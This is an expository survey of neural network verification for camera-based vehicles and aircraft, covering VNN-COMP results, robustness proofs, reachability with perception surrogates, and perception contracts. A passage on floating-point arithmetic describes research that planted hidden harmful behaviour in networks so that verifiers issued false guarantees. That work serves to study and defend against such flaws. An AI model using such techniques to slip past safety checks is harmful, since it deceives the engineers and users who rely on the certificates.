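VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verifiers on the same problems and on hardware of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 16 main benchmarks. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation, optimised slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. It settled 3,164 of 3,373 queries, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent.

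The total makes the field look stronger than it is, because almost a third of the queries concern tiny sentence classifiers, of a kind that could screen what people type into a chatbot. The winner settled all of those. Its results on some of the other benchmarks were more mixed:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per query | Proofs | Counter-examples | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 s | 139 | 47 | 0 |
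| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 min on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 s | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The people who proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks removed the easiest queries, so these are not success rates for typical images. The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. Some of the VGG16 queries allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most neurons decided. The transformers are about two thousand times smaller than VGG16, with two or three layers each, but straight lines fit the functions in their attention layers less well than they fit ReLU. Attention also makes proofs about a whole control loop require a lot of computation. No tool proved any property of the traffic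 sign networks, which are the closest of these networks to driving.

The tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark cannot confirm it because its designers removed the images for which they could find a counterexample. A faulty verifier that always answered "proved" might score just as well. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. Even α,β-CROWN gave one, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. A program that implements a sound method can still have bugs, so the organisers' long-term goal is to require proofs that a separate program can check.

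### What pixel robustness is worth to a car

Most of the image queries are about local robustness. A network N is robust at an image x, for a given ε, if N(x′) = N(x) for every image x′ whose pixel values each differ from those of x by at most ε. Researchers became interested in this property after finding that tiny, carefully chosen changes to an image can make a network give a completely different answer. A robustness proof rules this out for images within ε of x. This is useful against faint sensor noise or an attacker who can alter the image slightly, but much less useful for a car in an open environment.

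Most arrays of pixels are not possible photographs. Choosing all 1.8 million values of a camera image at random would produce something that looks like static. As ε grows, the set around a photograph includes more images that a camera would never record on a street. An error on just one of them can block the proof, even though the car would never encounter that image.

Many changes that the car will encounter are also outside the set. If a white lane marking shifts sideways by one pixel, the pixels along its edge turn from dark to light. An ε large enough to allow for this has to span most of the brightness range. The set then includes most possible images, and no useful property will hold for all of them. A raindrop on the lens causes the same problem. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* that a slight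 turn of the camera can change every pixel.

Robustness also compares the network's output on a changed image with its output on the original image, not with the truth. Suppose the network estimates that an obstacle 18 m away is 22 m away, and a verifier proves that no change to the image within ε moves the estimate by more than 0.1 m. The network then provably overestimates the distance by at least 3.9 m on all of those images, which is more than enough to cause a crash if the error persists. For this reason, Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, separately counts the images that a network classifies correctly and provably keeps classifying the same way.

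Training a network to be provably robust lowers its accuracy. Ladner and colleagues list results for some of the best networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. With ε at 2/255 of the brightness range, one network classified 83.5% of the images correctly and had robustness certificates for 66%. A network of the same design trained for 8/255 classified only 57% correctly and had certificates for 35%. Each certificate covers only images within ε of one stored image, so a new photograph taken on the road will almost certainly fall outside all of them.

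### Moving objects instead of changing pixels

A verifier can instead start from the camera's movement. MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark, gives the range of values each pixel takes as an indoor camera moves or turns, and the verifier checks whether the classification stays the same. The winner settled 99 of the 100 queries, 93 of them with a proof. But the camera turned only about a four-thousandth of a degree or moved about a hundredth of a millimetre, and the braking car moves about 75,000 times that distance between two frames.

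Separate ranges for each pixel lose information in the same way as the intervals in the two-neuron network. Suppose a thin white line moves from one pixel to the next. When it has covered a fraction t of the distance, the new pixel has brightness t and the old one 1 − t. The two always add up to 1, but separate ranges allow any total from 0 to 2. As before, the remedy is to write the bounds in terms of t. An earlier method called DeepG does this by bounding each pixel from above and below with linear functions of the movement, but it moves the whole image at once.

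Estornell and colleagues let each object move separately. One of their examples is Acrobot, a simulated arm with two joints. The user marks which pixels belong to each half of the arm. The upper half rotates about a fixed point, and the lower half rotates about the moving end of the upper half. The method bounds the pixels of each half in terms of the joint angles, then layers the halves over the background to get bounds for the complete image. These bounds are sound and can be passed to a verifier for the controller.

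This works for Acrobot because a simple drawing of an arm contains few objects, which move in known ways. On a street, someone would have to list every object and describe how its appearance changes. When a camera moves past a parked van, a previously hidden side of the van also comes into view, and shifting or rotating the old pixels cannot produce it.

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

Most of these proofs treat a network as if it calculated with real numbers, but computers round their results. In single precision (32-bit numbers), 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 instead of 1, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. The order of operations matters, since 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ + 1 gives the correct answer. A graphics processor adds long lists of numbers in an order that depends on the hardware, the software and how many images it processes at once.

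In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) used floating-point rounding to hide harmful behaviour in a network that recognises handwritten digits. One version was right 98.11% of the time in 64-bit arithmetic but 0.11% in 32-bit. Another, running on a graphics processor, was right 0.11% of the time when it received one image at a time and 98.11% when it received ten. The researchers tried ten verifier set-ups, and each missed at least two of the planted flaws. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not have helped, because the network is harmless when computed exactly.

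Murray first examined networks that nobody had tampered with. The certifier calculates a number L, the maximum amount that the winning class's lead can shrink per unit of change in the input. It certifies an image against changes of up to ε if the lead is greater than L·ε. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary networks, but only for changes between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are far too small to matter. The search found none at the usual values of ε.

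Murray then added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit network and cancelled it out in the next layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, but in single precision it made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The network was still 98.33% accurate, but at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) had already warned that a verifier that ignores rounding gives no guarantee against malicious weights. Rounding is probably a much smaller problem than rain for a car company that trains its own networks, but it matters more if the weights come from someone else.

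One solution is to calculate how far rounding could move the outputs and require a lead large enough to cover that as well. Murray's improved certifier does this in milliseconds per image for simple, fully connected networks and loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network instead of the network's mathematical formula. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports how eight general-purpose software verifiers did on 912 such tasks. In the most basic configuration, CBMC had the most correct answers, with 371 right and 121 wrong. ESBMC gave no wrong answers but solved only 162 tasks.

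## Proving the whole loop with a model of the camera

A software verifier can check the program that runs the network, but it does not model the car. To prove that the car stops in time, an analysis must follow the loop of sensor, perception, controller and physics through many steps. Perception and the controller are formulas, and engineers know the equations of motion, but the sensor is difficult to model. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), there is no established method for describing mathematically the range of images that a system might encounter. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a perception surrogate, a model that produces the images a camera might deliver in a given state.

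### Following the loop step by step

The reachable set contains all the states that a system can get into from given starting states. It usually has a complicated shape, so a tool computes an enclosure instead, which is a simple shape, such as a box, that is certain to contain the set. For the braking car, the calculation goes like this:

1. Start with a box of states, such as distances from 30 m to 30.6 m and speeds from 12 m/s to 12.3 m/s.
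2. Bound every pixel of the images that the surrogate can produce for those states.
3. Bound the brake commands that the perception network and controller can give for those images, using methods such as linear relaxation.
4. Put the box and the range of brake commands into the equations of motion to get a box for the next moment.
5. Check whether the new box contains a distance of 0 or less. If it does not, repeat from step 2.

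If the highest possible speed falls to 0 before any box reaches the obstacle, the car with the surrogate is safe for every starting state. If a box reaches the obstacle, the car may still be safe, because the box may contain states the car can never reach.

Tools for verifying loops without a camera are well established. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki et al., 2026) reports on an annual competition in which four tools were tested on 12 such problems. But the networks are small, and those in the 2023 edition generally had a few dozen neurons (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024, *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*). A camera adds an image generator and a vision network to every step, and the boxes can grow quickly.

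An aircraft that steers along a runway by camera shows why. Suppose it can misjudge its distance from the centre line by up to 0.2 m, and each step moves it back by half the perceived distance. If it starts within 1 m of the line, it is within 0.6 m after one step, and this bound keeps shrinking towards 0.2 m. But a tool that bounds the correction separately uses only the 1 m bound on the aircraft's distance from the line and the 0.6 m bound on the correction in either direction. It has to allow for an aircraft 1 m to the right steering another 0.6 m to the right, so its bound grows to 1.6 m. After six steps the bound is 13.5 m, so the tool cannot rule out the aircraft leaving a runway whose edges are 10 m from the line.

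Cai and colleagues call this "one-step error". They reduce it by attaching the equations of motion to the network as an extra layer. The verifier then bounds the next state directly and tracks how the aircraft's correction depends on its position.

More error builds up between steps. Earlier methods divide the states into a grid and, after each step, mark every cell that the box touches. With cells 0.5 m wide, the correct bound of 0.6 m rounds back up to 1 m, so the bound never gets below 1 m. Calculating two steps at once, which is called unrolling, gives 0.4 m, which rounds up to only 0.5 m. Cai and colleagues chain several copies of the surrogate, the network and the equations of motion into one large network and bound only the final result. On a taxiing benchmark, the older method's final enclosure was 175% larger than theirs. However, each extra step adds another copy of every network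 to the problem.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, measured where the excess size comes from in four simulated tasks, including braking. The bounds on the surrogate and the vision network caused an average of 67% to 78% of it, depending on the task, and the equations of motion caused the rest. The share due to vision was larger for larger starting boxes, because a wider range of positions produces a wider range of images.

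Splitting a box into smaller ones helps, but it matters which dimension the tool splits. Brake strength, for example, does not show in the current image, but it affects where the car will be later and so what later images show. A rule based only on the current action never split on brake strength, and left 83% of the braking problem undecided after 800 seconds. Geng and colleagues simulate the drive from the centre of each half of the box and split the dimension where the resulting actions differ most, which left 56% undecided.

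A tool can also work backwards from the crash. In the braking benchmark described below, the car slows at 2.53 m/s² even with the brakes off, so from 10 m/s it rolls to a stop in about 20 m. If it is 25 m from the obstacle at that speed, it cannot crash, whatever images the camera produces. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett combine the two directions in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026). They follow the boxes forward to an intermediate step and then show that no crash is reachable from there in the time that remains, so the boxes don't have to stay small for the whole drive.

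### Why proofs have a horizon

All these calculations cover a fixed number of steps, called the horizon. Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020) proved in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* that removing this limit makes the problem undecidable, which means no algorithm can determine, for every neural agent, whether it will eventually reach a given set of states. This is true in nondeterministic environments, where the same action can have several possible results, and even in environments where each action has only one.

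*The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (Schilling and Zimmermann, 2024) shows that no algorithm can decide for every control loop whether it reaches its target, even when the network is small and the physics is trivial. The proof builds a loop that runs a simple program with two counters. The state consists of the number of the program's next line and the values of the counters. Each pass through the network carries out one line, which adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, or jumps to another line if a counter is 0. The "physics" just copies the network's output into the next state. The loop reaches its target exactly when the program stops. Two counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so no algorithm can tell for every such program whether it will stop. The network needs only six hidden layers and whole-number weights.

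With a fixed horizon, the question becomes decidable for the environments that Akintunde and colleagues consider, although answering it can still take a very long time. The undecidability result means that no sound method can settle every case over unlimited runs, but such proofs are still possible for particular agents. In the runway example, every state within 1 m of the line leads to a state within 0.6 m of it, so the aircraft stays within 1 m forever. *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) presents a sound algorithm for unlimited runs of agents whose networks have memory. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti) extends such proofs to systems with several agents.

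A limited time horizon matters little when the task ends by itself. The braking benchmark runs for 238 steps, or 11.9 seconds, and a car that starts at 30 m/s stops within that time even without braking. An hour of ordinary driving at the same rate takes 72,000 steps, so a 238-step proof would cover only a small fraction of it.

### Stand-ins for the camera

The oldest surrogates are geometric. In a pinhole camera model, an object w metres wide at a distance of d metres covers f·w/d pixels, where f is the focal length in pixels. With f = 1,000, a car 1.8 m wide covers 100 pixels at 18 m and 50 pixels at 36 m. Mitra and colleagues describe a method for aircraft landing that rewrites this geometry as a neural network, so that a network verifier can analyse the camera and the controller together.

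Another method builds the surroundings out of triangles and looks for regions where the camera takes exactly the same picture from every position. The network gives the same output throughout such a region, so one calculation covers it. There can be as many regions as there are possible images, and scenes with up to 800 triangle edges took about an hour. A later version scales much better by handling ranges of images. The advantage of geometry is that anyone can check the formula, but someone has to model every object, and a pinhole formula does not include glare or raindrops. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems* also notes that realistic sensors are hard to model, especially when the environment disturbs them.

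Other surrogates learn from recorded images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other, a generator to produce images and a second network to tell them from real ones. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) introduced this approach for an aircraft taxiing in the flight simulator X-Plane. The images are greyscale and 8×16 pixels. The generator receives the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two random numbers between −0.8 and 0.8, which stand for everything else that changes the picture, such as how far along the runway the aircraft is. Joining the generator to the controller gives a network with 4 inputs instead of the controller's 128 pixels, which makes it much easier to analyse.

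These random numbers have no physical meaning, so nobody can say whether the range from −0.8 to 0.8 covers images taken at dusk. The GAN that Cai and colleagues built for braking takes four random numbers, each between −0.01 and 0.01. A proof for "all images" covers only the images a GAN generates from numbers in the chosen ranges, and narrowing those ranges makes the proof easier.

Geng and colleagues removed the random inputs. Their deterministic world model produces exactly one 96×96-pixel image for each state. (A "world model" usually describes how the environment responds to actions, but this one only draws the picture, and the equations of motion stay separate.) With the same verifier, the average enclosure was between 2 and 637 times smaller than with a GAN. Geng and colleagues argue that random inputs make the verifier cover images that the camera never takes. The criticism is fair,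 but their solution also removes real variation. With only one image per state, the proof covers only one kind of light and weather, which is a serious restriction in an open environment.

The stochastic world model of Akinwande and colleagues replaces the random numbers with physical quantities. In the colour version of the braking problem, the only such quantity is the height of the sun, which ranges from 0° to 90°. The car's state determines the shapes in the image, and the sun changes their appearance. A proof covers every height of the sun, which gives "all images" a clear meaning. The verifier also allows the sun to jump from the horizon to the zenith between two frames. Including these unrealistic jumps can make the proof harder but cannot make it wrong.

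### The emergency braking results

The braking benchmark uses the driving simulator CARLA. A car approaches a stationary obstacle, and the network estimates the distance from a 32×32 image. A controller turns this estimate and the true speed into a brake command 20 times a second. Starting distances run from 0 to 60 m and starting speeds from 0 to 30 m/s, divided into a grid of 10,000 cells, each 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. A cell counts as verified if the car stops in time from every state in it, for every image that the surrogate can produce. It counts as falsified if simulation finds a single crash.

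Akinwande and colleagues first run at least 5,000 random simulations per cell. They then apply forward analysis with splitting, unrolling, and backward analysis to the cells without a crash.

| Surrogate | Verifier | Verified | Falsified | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale GAN | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Greyscale GAN | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
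| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

In the greyscale version, forward analysis verified 2,208 cells, and tighter bounds with splitting added 551. Unrolling added only 3, and Akinwande and colleagues have not yet determined why. Backward analysis added 3,774. The last 20% of the cells took 880 of the 1,043 GPU-hours. In the colour version, the researchers had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. They estimate that the whole grid would take about 3,600 GPU-hours. They had to use their own surrogate for this version because the verification problem with the earlier colour GAN did not fit in the memory of an H100, a data-centre GPU.

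These totals include many cells in which the camera makes no difference. The car slows at 2.53 m/s² with the brakes off and at 7.93 m/s² with them fully on. These rates imply that the car stops in time in almost 3,800 cells even if it never brakes, and that about 3,300 others contain a state from which even full braking would not stop it in time. The network's output can matter only in the remaining 2,900 or so.

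In greyscale, Akinwande and colleagues also decided all of the 2,900 cells that test perception, which is a real advance. Backward analysis verified 3,774 cells, almost exactly the number in which the car needs no brakes. These include every cell that Cai and colleagues had verified, so the earlier proofs probably did not test perception. The colour result is weaker than "over 80% decided" suggests. Its undecided cells are almost certainly among the 2,900, so fewer than four in ten of those were decided.

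The colour result also depends on a change to the network. The original benchmark estimates distance with an attention head, a final stage that relates distant parts of the image to one another. Akinwande and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional head, which applies small filters to neighbouring pixels and is easier to bound. They then compared three heads, giving each 10 GPU-hours on the same group of cells:

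| Perception head | Parameters | Mean distance error | Cells verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.384 m | 120 |
| Small attention | 112,000 | 0.383 m | 55 |
| Original attention | 1.73 million | 0.166 m | 10 |

A network with attention yielded less than half as many proofs as one of about the same size and accuracy without it. The original head was more than twice as accurate as the convolutional one but yielded a twelfth as many proofs. An engineer who needs a proof today therefore has a reason to choose the less accurate network. The proofs also have the rounding problem described earlier, because Akinwande and colleagues calculate the bounds in 32-bit arithmetic and do not claim the bounds are sound against rounding errors.

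### How much carries over to a real camera

The theorem applies to a car whose camera produces the surrogate's images. Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces. The colour surrogate is two steps removed from a real camera, because it imitates a simulator that itself imitates a street. Its training and test data are 13,056 frames from one simulated town. It has an input for the height of the sun, but none for rain, dirt on the lens or a different obstacle.

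If the verifier finds a crash using the surrogate, engineers can recreate the situation in the simulator or on a test track and see whether the crash happens there too. They have no comparable check for a proof, so they rely on measuring how closely the surrogate resembles the camera.

One common measure is structural similarity, which compares local patterns of light and dark and equals 1 for identical images. On held-out test frames, the colour world model scored 0.823 and the earlier colour GAN 0.489. The greyscale GAN had the lowest score, 0.449, and according to Akinwande and colleagues it reproduces the scene's average brightness but loses its structure. The only complete result nevertheless uses the greyscale GAN as its surrogate. The comparison may be unfair to the GANs, because their training data are unpublished and may have looked different from the test frames.

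A good score would not settle the question either, because it averages over pixels and frames. Suppose a distant obstacle covers 4 of the 1,024 pixels in a 32×32 image. A surrogate that omitted it but drew everything else perfectly might get those 4 pixels wrong by half the brightness range. Its root-mean-square error, a typical error per pixel, would be only 0.03, well below the 0.118 of the colour world model, the best of the braking surrogates.

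Geng and colleagues therefore also measure how much the controller's action changes when a generated image replaces a real one. On a task in which a small car has to drive up a hill, they trained one model to match only the images and another to match the actions as well. The first had a slightly lower image error, but its action error was 13 times larger (0.248 against 0.018). When they gave action matching too much weight, the actions stayed accurate but the images became much worse, which means the model had fitted the controller instead of the camera. Such a model could be misleading as soon as engineers retrain the controller.

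Similarity scores compare one generated image with one real image, but a proof requires the surrogate's whole range of images to include the real ones. The 2021 taxiing work addresses this with a recall measure, which finds the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator can produce. A large distance reveals a gap in the surrogate, but small distances show only that the surrogate covers the collected images. If the data include no images of a runway in fog, the surrogate's failure to produce them does not affect the score. A generator that could produce every possible image would have perfect recall but be useless, because no controller is safe against every possible image.

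*Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2025) assumes that, for every state and every environment, the surrogate can produce an image within a distance ε of the real one. A verifier can then enlarge the surrogate's set of images by ε, and a proof for the enlarged set also holds for the real system. The proof of this theorem is short, but because the assumption covers every environment, no number of test images can confirm that ε is large enough, though a single one can show that it is too small.

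The value of ε would also have to be large. The colour world model's error of 0.118 is about 30/255 of the brightness range, even though the model received the correct height of the sun for each frame. If ε limits the error of each pixel, it would probably have to be at least that large. The provably robust image classifiers mentioned earlier already lost much of their accuracy at 8/255.

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, do not use a surrogate. For the taxiing aircraft, they laid a grid of 101×101×101 points over the sideways position, the distance along the runway and the heading. At each point they rendered a 360×200 colour image in X-Plane and recorded how the controller steered. They then worked backwards to find the states that lead off the runway. This is an approximation and not a proof, because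 the aircraft may behave differently between the grid points, but the images are much more detailed than 8×16 pixels. They found that the position estimates are worst near the edge of the runway, where the aircraft has the least room to correct its course, because the camera captures only a small part of the runway when the aircraft there points away from the centre line.

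## Verifying with measured perception errors

Engineers can also leave images out of the analysis. They run the real network on labelled photographs, record how its estimates differ from the truth in each state, and verify the controller and the physics against those errors. A single map from the true state s to the estimate ŝ replaces the camera and the network. The analysis uses only the network's estimates, so the network's size does not matter.

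### From a confusion matrix to a probability of failure

A confusion matrix counts how often a classifier gives each possible answer for each true class. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, used such tables to analyse an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway by camera. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360×200 pixels. They ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images, and divided the aircraft's sideways position into five ranges and its heading into three. The counts for the heading were:

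| True heading | Read as left | Read as straight | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 |

Dividing each count by its row total gives a probability. For example, an aircraft that points straight ahead appears to point left with probability 2,139/7,035 = 0.304. These probabilities, the controller's rules and a simple model of the aircraft together form a Markov chain, in which the probability of moving to each next state depends only on the current state. PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, then calculates how likely the aircraft is to get more than 8 m from the centre line or to turn more than 35° away from it. PRISM accounts for every possible run of the model, including rare ones that a simulation might miss.

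Suppose the aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. The published probabilities imply that the controller keeps it straight only 61% of the time. In 27% of cases the controller steers right, usually because the network has misread the heading as left, and the aircraft ends up right of the line and pointing right. From there, the probability that another misreading makes the controller steer right again is 3.7%, and this second turn takes the aircraft too far. About 1% of runs therefore fail within two steps.

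PRISM needed less than a tenth of a second for runs of 30 steps. But the probabilities are only estimates, and replacing them with ranges that allow for the limited number of images slowed the analysis so much that it got no further than four steps in two hours.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tried a runtime guard, which rejects images that the network will probably misread. After a rejection the system takes another picture, and after ten rejections in a row it aborts. They derived the guard's rules from TaxiNet's neuron activity on a separate set of images. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed. On those, the network's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 65.8% for position and from 70% to 76% for heading, and the calculated risk of failure fell.

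If each picture independently has a 17.9% chance of rejection, ten rejections in a row should happen about 3 times in 100 million. But a low sun that spoils one picture will probably spoil the next nine as well, so the rejections are not independent.

The method assumes that the labelled images are independent samples of what the camera will see in use. In a talk on this work, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Pasareanu responds to the worry about unrepresentative data by calling this an average-case analysis, and adds that a system should be safe at least in the average case. That is a reasonable minimum, but a system that meets it may still be dangerous in conditions such as fog.

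Engineers can use the same measurements to design a controller. In *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems With Deep-Learning Perception Components*, Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2024) did this for a simulated robot that decides at each waypoint whether to proceed or wait for another moving agent to pass. They measured separate error rates for inputs that pass or fail certain checks, such as whether the network's confidence is at least 0.8. The controller can then use a more cautious policy when a prediction is less reliable.

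They class the network's errors as aleatoric because the network no longer learns once it is in use. I think this is only partly right. Whether a given image will mislead a fixed network may be a matter of chance, but there is also epistemic uncertainty, because the error rates come from one data set and nobody knows how different they would be elsewhere.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a stated relation between the true state and the perceived state that is strong enough to prove the system safe. It sets limits on the errors and needs no probabilities. For the braking car at 15 m/s, with d for the true distance and d̂ for the network's estimate, a suitable contract is:

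d̂ ≤ d + 2.25 m

The frames are 0.75 m apart, so one of them falls where the true distance is between 15 m and 15.75 m. Under the contract, the reading in that frame is at most 15.75 + 2.25 = 18 m, so the car starts braking there at the latest, with at least the 15 m it needs. The original example assumed the same over-reading in every frame, but this argument lets the error vary between frames as long as it never exceeds 2.25 m. Under-readings need no limit, since they only make the car brake early. A separate requirement has to rule out a car that brakes for everything, since it would be useless.

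The permitted error can also depend on the state. At 12 m/s the car needs 9.6 m to stop and covers 0.6 m between frames, so it can tolerate an over-reading of up to 7.8 m. At 16 m/s it can tolerate only 0.13 m. Mitra and colleagues explain that a single error limit for all states works in fairly constant surroundings but becomes too restrictive as conditions vary. Researchers therefore write contracts as logical formulas, decision trees or small neural networks.

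A contract requires evidence of both correctness and conformance. Correctness means that the system, given its controller and physics, is safe whenever the contract holds. Engineers can prove this with established methods, as in the argument about 15.75 m. Conformance means that the real camera and network satisfy the contract, which engineers check by comparing estimates with known true states. A looser contract is easier for the network to satisfy but harder to prove safe. Mitra and colleagues describe methods that search among the contracts that guarantee safety for the one that best fits the data.

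Researchers first applied this to lane keeping for simulated vehicles and agricultural robots, where the state had only three variables and the equations of motion were fairly simple. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to an aircraft that lands by camera and a drone that flies through a series of gates, whose states have 6 or 12 variables. Its algorithm refines a contract using both the data and the safety requirement.

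The landing study also used contracts to find safe lighting conditions, using the shrinking method described earlier for operational design domains. It narrowed a wide range of ambient light and sun angles until the contract guaranteed a safe touchdown. Mitra and colleagues note that the search is certain to finish only if it always keeps at least one condition in which the system works. The study identified a low sun as a possible cause of failure, which is more useful to an airport than a verdict of "unsafe" because it suggests when not to use the system. But the search can only remove conditions in the starting set, and a set defined by light and sun angle leaves out conditions such as a wet runway or a dirty lens.

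### The least that perception has to do

A contract may be stricter than safety requires. The braking car avoids a crash if at least one frame taken at 15 m or more gives a reading of 18 m or less, even if the readings in other frames are bad. This is the weakest assumption that keeps the car safe, because any perception system that violates it can cause a crash.

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, derive such assumptions automatically. For the taxiing aircraft, the method works as follows:

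1. Check that the aircraft is safe when every estimate is correct. This exposes mistakes in the controller.
2. Remove the camera and the network, and let the estimates take any value at all.
3. Work backwards from the failures and mark every estimate that could lead to one.
4. Keep all the sequences of estimates that avoid the marked ones.

The result is provably the weakest possible assumption for the model. The method needs no images, so it can give developers a target before the network exists.

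One of the resulting rules covers an aircraft more than 2.7 m to the right of the line and pointing more than about 12° to the right. The network may classify this correctly, or it may classify the aircraft as near the line and pointing right, or as to the right and pointing straight. All three outputs make the controller turn left, which is the only safe action. Scoring the network on accuracy would count two of them as errors, although they do no harm.

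The assumption can be written using only the estimates, so that a computer can check it during use. This version is also surprisingly small. With position divided into 3 ranges, the model of the controller and aircraft had 99 states and the assumption had 7. With 101 ranges, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301, and the calculation took 82 seconds.

TaxiNet is not accurate enough to satisfy the rule above. If its errors in position and heading are independent, as the published model assumes, the measured rates imply that it breaks the rule on about 26% of images taken in that state. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that contracts cannot quantify how safe a system is when its perception fails to meet them. A confusion matrix still gives a probability in that case. Mitra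 and colleagues describe an intermediate approach using a tool called PACTI. The user sets a minimum probability of meeting the system's requirement, and PACTI calculates which occasional perception errors are acceptable.

### Why the network alone cannot prove the contract

The network verifiers described earlier cannot check the contract, because it contains the true distance d and a network verifier has access only to pixels. By the pinhole formula, a car 1.8 m wide covers 100 pixels at 18 m, and an object half as wide covers the same 100 pixels at 9 m. If the two images are identical, the network has to give the same answer for both. An answer of 18 m is right for the car but 9 m too long for the smaller object, and no analysis of the network's weights can reveal which one was in front of the camera.

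A verifier could check the contract if it also had a formula for the images that each true distance can produce. That requires a perception surrogate, and it is hard to show that the surrogate matches the camera. Păsăreanu and colleagues consider it infeasible to prove the taxiing assumption for the real camera and network. They suggest using the assumption for training, testing and checks during operation.

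In practice, engineers therefore combine a proof of correctness with measurements of conformance. This division is still useful because the proof does not have to change when the company trains a new network, and the measurements can use the real camera. But the measurements cover only the conditions that engineers tested. Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) observe in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* that earlier work on contracts and probabilistic models had not investigated how changes in the images affect the guarantees.

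### Errors that last from frame to frame

Even in familiar conditions, an error rate per image can be badly misleading, because it doesn't show whether errors in successive frames are independent. Suppose one frame falls 18 m from the obstacle, so that the braking car has five frames in which braking still suffices, at 18, 17.25, 16.5, 15.75 and 15 m, and the network misses the obstacle in 5% of frames. If the misses are independent, the chance of missing all five is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If the network either sees the obstacle in all five frames or misses it in all five, the chance is 1 in 20, which is 160,000 times higher. The confusion matrix is the same in both cases.

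Even partly correlated errors can make a run of misses much more likely. Suppose glare affects one approach in twenty, and on those approaches the network misses each frame with probability 0.8. On all other approaches it misses only about one frame in a hundred. The overall miss rate is still about 5%, but the chance of missing all five frames is now about 1 in 60.

Consecutive frames show almost the same scene, so independence is a poor default. The Markov chain for TaxiNet nevertheless draws a new error at every step. Watson and colleagues removed part of this problem by dividing the images into bright and dark ones. TaxiNet judged the heading correctly in 91% of the bright images and 54% of the dark ones. They then calculated the chance that the aircraft leaves the taxiway or turns too far within 40 steps, given at least a 90% chance that it starts on the line and points straight:

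| Lighting | Worst-case probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright throughout | 3.0% |
| Bright for 20 steps, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark for 20 steps, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark throughout | 55.1% |
| Chosen afresh at every step | 30.7% |

The last row is the original method, which pooled all the images. The overall accuracy of 70% implies that about 43% of the images were bright. If 43% of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark, the average risk would be about 33%, close to the pooled figure. Pooling therefore gives a reasonable average here, but the pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright run and much too low for a dark one. The average in the braking example is far more sensitive to correlation because a crash there takes five misses in a row, while the taxiing model can fail after two bad steps. Assuming independence is therefore most dangerous when a design relies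 on several chances to get something right.

Watson and colleagues warn that their models are highly simplified and that the failure probabilities should be treated with caution. Within each kind of lighting, the model still draws each step's error independently, although a skid mark or a faded line could mislead the network for several seconds. Engineers can add causes like these to the model, but only if they think of them.

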